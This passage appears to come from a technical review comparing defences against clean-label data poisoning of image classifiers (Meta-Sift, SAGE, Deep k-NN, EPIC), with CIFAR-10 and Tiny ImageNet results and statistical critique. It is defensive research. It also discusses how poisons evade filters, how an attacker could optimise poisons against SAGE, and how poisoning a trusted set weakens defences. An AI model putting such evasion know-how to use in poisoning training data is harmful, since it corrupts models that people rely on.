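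Later papers also differ on how much a few poisoned images in the trusted set weaken a defense. *GARD* (2026) uses 20,000 clean images, 20 for each of 1,000 classes, to remove a backdoor from a model that matches images with text. Adding one triggered image with the wrong label raised attack success from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. The first added image was a tiny share of the whole set but one of only 21 in the relevant class. A detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) was much less affected. When 5% of its trusted images carried the attacker's trigger, the AUROC of its three versions fell by 0.05 to 0.12.

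All these experiments used dirty-label poisons, which a careful person has a fair chance of noticing. Clean-label poisons are more likely to get into a verified set, and few experiments have measured how much harm they do there.

### Meta-Sift: finding clean images automatically

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for defenders who have no trusted source of images. It rests on the idea that a model trained on clean images should have a high loss on poisoned ones. The method therefore looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1:

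1. Train a model on all the images for one epoch.
2. Use a second, very small network to turn each image's current loss into a weight.
3. Adjust the small network so that a model trained mainly on the high-weight images has a high loss on the low-weight ones. Update both networks in this way for one pass through the data.
4. Repeat the process with different random seeds, and weigh randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of every image.
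5. Average the weights, and take the images with the highest weights in each class.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class, and included no poisons under any of 12 attacks. The attacks included Poison Frogs, Narcissus and a label-consistent backdoor, each of which poisoned 10% of a class. A random selection of 100 images from that class would have included about ten poisons.

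Simpler rules did badly. One reconstructs a typical image of each class from the poisoned model and chooses the images closest to it. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it chose from the base class were poisons. This fits the design of the Narcissus trigger, which resembles the base class more strongly than real members do.

Meta-Sift only has to find 100 safe images among 5,000, so it can skip any doubtful image, whereas a filter has to identify the poisons. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift as a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. Across nine triggerless tests on CIFAR-10, this removed between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisons on average. Random deletion would have removed ten, so the ranking did better than chance, but most of the discarded images were clean. Clean images that are hard to classify also have a high loss, so they probably take up many of the lowest ranks.

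### SAGE: a vote among verified examples

SAGE uses verified poisons as well as clean images, so it has examples of what to look for. A defence that relies on clean images alone has to treat anything unusual as suspect, because those images show only what normal ones look like.

The default set has 22 images from the suspect data, with two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisons from the base class. SAGE compares each remaining image with these 22 using features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. It does not fit anything to the 22 images, which are far too few to train a classifier.

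Han and colleagues train this network to compare images instead of training it as an ordinary classifier. Each training step uses four groups of 200 images, and each group has two images from each of the 100 classes. One group keeps its labels and serves as the reference. The network predicts the labels of the other three groups from their similarity to the reference images, and every group takes a turn as the reference. To predict well, the network has to place images of the same class close together. Training takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

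To check an image x, SAGE measures the cosine similarity sⱼ between its feature vector and that of each verified image j. Let gⱼ be 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score is

ĝ(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

This is a weighted vote in which more similar images count for more. The scale τ, learned during training, controls how much more. SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

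Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 with both verified poisons and 0.6 with all 20 clean images. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 2exp(0.9τ) gives

ĝ = 1 / (1 + 10 exp(−0.3τ))

With τ = 13, the score is about 0.83 and SAGE deletes the image, but with τ = 3.5 the score is about 0.22 and SAGE keeps it. To be deleted, an image needs to be only 0.18 more similar to the poisons than to the clean images at τ = 13, compared with 0.66 at τ = 3.5.

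The paper's appendix reports both scales for what seems to be the same network. One table gives 13.05 for a network with 256 outputs, and another gives 3.53 for a reference group of 200 images. The standard version of SAGE has both settings, and the two tables give almost the same accuracy, 73.3% and 73.5%. Han and colleagues do not explain why the scales differ, so anyone who rebuilds SAGE from the paper should check which one they get.

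SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every triggerless CIFAR-10 test, which is surprising for a network the attacker never used. But the network may be less independent than it looks, because it has a ResNet-18 at its core and was trained on CIFAR-100. The benchmark that Han and colleagues followed uses collision attacks made for a ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

That can't explain its success against gradient matching, which involves no collision. SAGE only requires the poisons to resemble each other more than they resemble clean images of their class. Small changes made by the same algorithm might give the poisons a common texture. Adding random changes of the same size to clean images and counting how many SAGE deletes would help test this, but Han and colleagues don't report this control.

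### Clean examples from every class

Han and colleagues compared the balanced set with one whose clean images they drew at random, regardless of class. Two verified poisons were enough to find most of the others with the balanced set, while the random set required about five. They also lost 180 to 220 clean images with the balanced set, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 with the random one.

The formula suggests why. Suppose an ordinary frog has a similarity of 0.8 with all other frogs, poisoned or not, and 0.2 with everything else, and let τ be 13. The other classes have almost no weight, so the vote is between the two poisons and however many clean frogs are in the set.

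| Clean frogs in the verified set | Score of an ordinary frog | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.499 | kept, barely |
| 1 | 0.67 | deleted |
| 0 | 0.996 | deleted |

If 20 clean images are drawn at random from ten equal classes, there is a 12% chance that none is a frog and a 27% chance that only one is. In those cases SAGE could delete a large part of the frog class. Real poisons and frogs are not all equally similar, but a few such draws would be enough to produce average losses of this size.

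The figure of 180 to 220 does not match the paper's other results. In the main tests with the same attacks and budget (ε = 8), SAGE deleted between 844 and 995 images, of which 482 to 500 were poisons and about 350 to 500 were clean. A balanced set has a large advantage whichever count is right.

### What the verified set takes for granted

Someone has to find two poisons first, so the work involves more than checking 22 images. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who recognises every poison would look through about 200 randomly chosen images to find two. The annotators in the *META-SIFT* study recognised fewer than 14% of the image-only poisons. At that rate, they would need to look through more than 1,400 images and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. Han and colleagues have in mind a forensic investigation, perhaps after an incident, and SAGE fits that situation better than routine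 screening.

The examples treated as clean also have to be free of poison. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when they aren't, and leave this to future work. In the worked example with τ = 13, replacing one of the 20 clean images with an unnoticed poison, also at similarity 0.9, lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.59. Replacing two, the same number as the verified poisons, lowers it to 0.46, and SAGE keeps the image.

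Han and colleagues also did not test an attacker who prepares for SAGE. Such an attacker could make each poison less similar to the other poisons or more similar to clean images. They argue this is difficult without the extractor's weights or knowledge of which images the expert will verify. But the training recipe is published and training takes half an hour, so an attacker could build similar networks and optimise the poisons against them, much as Zhu and colleagues did with substitutes for the victim network.

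Han and colleagues consider a more basic threat, in which the attacker deliberately varies the poisons and accepts that each will be less effective. Hiding the extractor and the verified set would not prevent this, because SAGE depends on the unverified poisons resembling the verified ones. For the same reason, SAGE would have trouble if two attackers had poisoned the dataset and the expert had found examples from only one.

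## The detectors compared on the same poisons

Most of the filters above were tested in separate trials, with different networks, budgets and numbers of poisons, so their results can't be ranked directly. Han and colleagues ran five filters on the same triggerless poisons. They made sets of 500 CIFAR-10 poisons by feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, at ε = 8, 16 and 22, with 20 trials for each combination.

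For the first two attacks, the attacker knew the victim's pretrained ResNet-18. For gradient matching, the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and the attacker knew its architecture but not its weights. Deep k-NN used k = 5,000, the class size. SAGE used its usual 22 verified examples, including two poisons.

In the table, "34 / 221" means the filter deleted 221 images on average, 34 of them poisons. Han and colleagues do not report these counts for Confusion Training.

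| Attack and filter | Poisons / all deleted, ε = 8 | Attack success | Accuracy | Poisons / all deleted, ε = 22 | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature collision**, no filter | – | 15% | 94.6% | – | 35% | 94.6% |
| Deep k-NN | 34 / 221 | 0% | 93.9% | 115 / 303 | 10% | 94.8% |
| EPIC | 388 / 9,192 | 0% | 94.7% | 374 / 9,196 | 0% | 94.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 37 / 1,000 | 15% | 92.3% | 30 / 1,000 | 35% | 92.6% |
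| Confusion Training | – | 5% | 94.7% | – | 20% | 94.2% |
| SAGE | 490 / 995 | 0% | 92.6% | 496 / 831 | 0% | 94.3% |
| **Bullseye Polytope**, no filter | – | 100% | 94.6% | – | 95% | 94.6% |
| Deep k-NN | 65 / 252 | 20% | 94.7% | 219 / 406 | 10% | 94.8% |
| EPIC | 448 / 9,243 | 10% | 94.7% | 427 / 9,290 | 0% | 94.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 70 / 1,000 | 25% | 91.6% | 105 / 1,000 | 40% | 92.6% |
| Confusion Training | – | 45% | 94.2% | – | 25% | 95.0% |
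| SAGE | 500 / 847 | 0% | 93.7% | 500 / 858 | 0% | 94.3% |
| **Gradient matching**, no filter | – | 75% | 94.9% | – | 100% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 19 / 205 | 10% | 89.7% | 56 / 242 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 58 / 19,405 | 10% | 87.9% | 57 / 20,002 | 5% | 88.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 24 / 1,000 | 20% | 89.1% | 59 / 1,000 | 60% | 88.4% |
| Confusion Training | – | 10% | 90.4% | – | 15% | 91.2% |
| SAGE | 482 / 844 | at most 5% | 89.8% | 496 / 827 | at most 5% | 90.3% |

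SAGE clearly found the most poisons. EPIC also found most of them in the two transfer-learning attacks, but it deleted 18% of the data to do so. Deleting that many images at random would have removed about 92 poisons, so EPIC did much better than chance on those two attacks, but it did worse than chance against gradient matching.

Deep k-NN deleted 186 to 188 clean images in each of the nine tests, whatever the attack or budget. The variation between trials came almost entirely from the poisons. Deep k-NN therefore probably used features from one fixed network throughout, even for gradient matching, where the victim had no network until after filtering.

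Han and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, with ε = 8 and a VGG-16 trained from scratch. The 250 poisons made up half of a 500-image class.

| Filter | Poisons found, of 250 | All images deleted | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 61.5% |
| Deep k-NN | 78 | 220 | 20% | 55.8% |
| EPIC | 87 | 40,036 | 30% | 55.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 13 | 1,000 | 50% | 58.7% |
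| Confusion Training | not reported | not reported | 25% | 60.3% |
| SAGE | 126 | 187 | 10% | 61.7% |

SAGE found only half of the poisons here, compared with at least 96% in every CIFAR-10 test, but it still had the best recall and precision.

### Why Deep k-NN found so few collision poisons

In 2020, *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* reported finding 799 of 800 collision poisons. In the new comparison, the same test found 7% of them at ε = 8 and 23% at ε = 22. The two trials differed in several ways:

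| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pixel changes | soft penalty, no cap | hard cap of 8, 16 or 22 |
| Target blended into the base image | yes | not mentioned, and the cap would remove much of a 30% blend |
| Poisons per attack | 50 | 500 |
| Network | small AlexNet, 74.6% accurate | ResNet-18, 94.6% accurate |
| Poison sets included | only those that had succeeded | all 20 |

The number of poisons is not the cause, because even if all 500 were packed tightly around the target, the counting rule would require a k of only 999.

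Including the failed attacks in the average also explains little of the difference. At ε = 8, three of the 20 undefended attacks succeeded. Across all 20 trials, Deep k-NN found 34.0 poisons on average, with a standard deviation of 33.4. The average for a share s of the trials can exceed the overall average by at most √((1 − s)/s) standard deviations, which is 2.38 for three trials in 20. Deep k-NN could therefore have found at most about 114 poisons, or 23%, on average in the three successful attacks.

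The likely cause is that the cap left the collisions unfinished. With k equal to the class size, the vote roughly measures which class is closer as a whole. If the two classes were equally spread out, a frog that had moved 40% of the way to the airplanes would still have mostly frogs around it, and the test would keep it.

The effect of the budget ε fits this explanation. As ε rose from 8 to 16 to 22, Deep k-NN found 34, 85 and 115 collision poisons, and the undefended attack succeeded 15%, 25% and 35% of the time. But Han and colleagues did not report how close the poisons came to their targets, so they have not tested the explanation.

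The network may matter as much as the cap. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the frog experiment without a cap, and the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when they changed the victim from AlexNet to ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues kept the soft penalty in a transfer-learning trial, and collision succeeded on only eight of 20 poison sets (40%), barely more than the 35% that Han and colleagues measured with ε = 22.

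The Bullseye results are harder to explain by incomplete movement alone. At ε = 8, the undefended attack succeeded every time, but Deep k-NN found only 13% of the poisons. If the attack had matched the poisons' average features to the target's, as it aims to, a linear classifier trained on clean data would give the poisons an average score equal to the target's. If only 13% of the poisons were on the target's side of the boundary, they would then have to be, on average, at least 6.7 times as far from it as the rest.

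That seems unlikely. Perhaps the average also stopped short, but 500 poisons were still enough to move the boundary. Or perhaps Deep k-NN used features from a different network than the one under attack, where the poisons could still look like ordinary members of their class. Han and colleagues do not say which network Deep k-NN used.

Running the vote in the attacked network and measuring each poison's distance from the target would help settle this. Researchers could then restore the soft penalty, the blend and AlexNet, one at a time, to see which reproduces the 2020 result.

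Even if the soft penalty is responsible, restoring it would not necessarily make the test fairer. De Gaspari and colleagues note that the penalty doesn't guarantee that a poison still looks like its label, and they prefer a hard cap. The near-perfect recall reported in 2020 may therefore have depended partly on changes that a person could have noticed.

### Few poisons deleted, but most attacks stopped

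At ε = 8, Deep k-NN left an average of about 435 of the 500 Bullseye poisons in the data, but attack success fell from 100% to 20%. Uneven deletion across trials can't explain the drop, because even if all the deleted poisons came from the 16 trials in which the attack failed, those trials would have kept about 419 poisons each on average.

Earlier evidence suggests that such a small deletion should have had little effect. When Aghakhani and colleagues used Deep k-NN to remove an average of 4.3 of ten Bullseye poisons, the attack's success rate fell only from 57.75% to 49.25%.

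The deleted poisons may have been the most important ones. The vote catches poisons that lie among images of another class in feature space, and these probably influence the boundary near the target most. Deleting 65 randomly chosen poisons instead, along with the same clean images, would test this.

Another possibility is that the attack needs nearly all of its poisons. Yang and colleagues estimated that about 90% of Bullseye poisons were necessary in transfer learning. If that means 450 out of 500, 435 would be too few. At ε = 8, Meta-Sift removed 70 poisons and cut success to 25%, which fits this explanation. But at ε = 22 it removed 105, and the attack still succeeded 40% of the time, so no single threshold can apply to every target and budget.

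EPIC's results don't fit a simple threshold either. At ε = 16, it missed an average of only 19 Bullseye poisons, but the attack succeeded in three of the 20 trials. EPIC deletes images during training, so some poisons may have influenced the network before it removed them. The number it found also varied widely between trials, so it may have missed many more than 19 in those three.

The retraining itself may also have weakened the attacks. Other filters showed the same sign of this as Deep k-NN did earlier, a large loss of accuracy after few deletions. In the gradient-matching trials, every filtered model was between 87.9% and 91.2% accurate, compared with about 94.9% without a filter. On Tiny ImageNet, Deep k-NN deleted 220 of 100,000 images and SAGE deleted 187, but their models were 55.8% and 61.7% accurate, a gap that so few deletions can hardly explain.

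A different training procedure could explain both the lower accuracy and some of the failed attacks. The evidence for this is weaker in transfer learning, where Deep k-NN's Bullseye models at ε = 8 were as accurate as the undefended ones, and Meta-Sift's models lost about two points of accuracy in the collision trials without any drop in attack success. Retraining might therefore explain the gradient-matching results better than the Bullseye ones.

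Yang and colleagues' shorter, 40-epoch trial with gradient matching strengthens that suspicion. Deep k-NN lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points in that trial, and attack success fell only slightly, from 25% to 21%. In Han and colleagues' trials, accuracy fell by five points and attack success fell from 75% to 10%.

Retraining on the unfiltered data with identical settings would help here too. If Bullseye Polytope then succeeded about 20% of the time, Deep k-NN's deletions would have had little effect on the result. If it still succeeded every time, the deletions must matter, and the test with randomly chosen poisons would show whether it matters which ones are deleted. Dey and Islam used one training recipe for all their defended and undefended models, so that any differences would come from the data.

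Their trials on relabelled images also showed that finding more poisons eventually stops reducing attack success. A filter's recall therefore can't be worked out from attack success, even when training is identical.

### What the removal counts change

Attack success alone can make two very different filters look equally good. Against gradient matching at ε = 16, EPIC and SAGE both reduced it to 5%:

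| Filter | Poisons deleted, of 500 | Clean images deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | about 60 | about 20,115 | 0.3% |
| SAGE | about 480 | about 417 | 54% |

SAGE would be far more useful to a defender who wants to investigate the attack or train other models on the cleaned data, because EPIC left most of the poisons in place.

However, how much deleting clean images lowers accuracy depends on how the victim trains. In the transfer-learning trials, EPIC deleted over 9,000 images without lowering accuracy, while SAGE deleted fewer than 1,000 and its models were 0.3 to 2 points less accurate than undefended ones. A defender who cares only about that one model might reasonably choose EPIC.

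SAGE is also more precise partly because it is the only filter in the comparison that starts with verified poisons, whose labels reveal the base class. With that information, EPIC could search one class instead of ten. In the Bullseye trial at ε = 8, it would then delete about 800 clean images instead of 8,800, assuming its false alarms are spread evenly over the classes. SAGE deleted about 350. The labels would not help EPIC find more gradient-matching poisons, so SAGE would still have higher recall on those.

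### How much 20 trials can show

With 20 trials, each success adds five points to the measured success rate. If an attack's true success rate after filtering were 10%, it would still fail in all 20 trials about 12% of the time. When none of the 20 trials succeeds, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 14%. SAGE's Bullseye result is stronger if the three budgets can be combined, because no successes in 60 trials lowers that limit to about 5%.

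The collision results are weak evidence of how well the filters stop attacks, because undefended feature collision succeeded in only three to seven of the 20 trials. At ε = 8, a filter needed to prevent three successes to reduce the attack's success rate to 0%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found the attack weak, measuring 18% success over 100 trials with the same budget and number of poisons.

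The Tiny ImageNet success rates are also uncertain. SAGE reduced the number of successful attacks from six to two, which could easily be chance. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack needs a large fraction of its poisons, because it mostly failed after SAGE removed half of them, but four fewer successes are weak evidence for that.

Han and colleagues independently tested EPIC, which Yang and colleagues designed, and their results partly matched the original ones. Both groups found that EPIC greatly reduced gradient matching's success on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, four of Yang and colleagues' ten poison sets succeeded without EPIC, and EPIC stopped all four, but Han and colleagues found no improvement in 20 trials.

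The undefended results don't always agree either. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against a ResNet-18 at ε = 8. Han and colleagues followed the same benchmark but found a rate of 75%, or 15 of 20 trials. If the true rate were 45%, at least 15 successes in 20 trials would occur less than 1% of the time, so the attacks or the training probably differed.

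SAGE's designers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test of its recall would be especially valuable. Shared pretraining data now looks less likely to explain that recall. SAGE's feature extractor and the victim's network in the original benchmark were both trained on CIFAR-100, which might have made the poisons easier to find. But the undefended transfer-learning models in this comparison were 94.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, while Schwarzschild and colleagues reached only 80.4% with frozen CIFAR-100 features and 2,500 training images. Using all 50,000 images would help, but probably not by 14 points, so the victim's network here had probably already been trained on CIFAR-10, or else training updated all of its layers.
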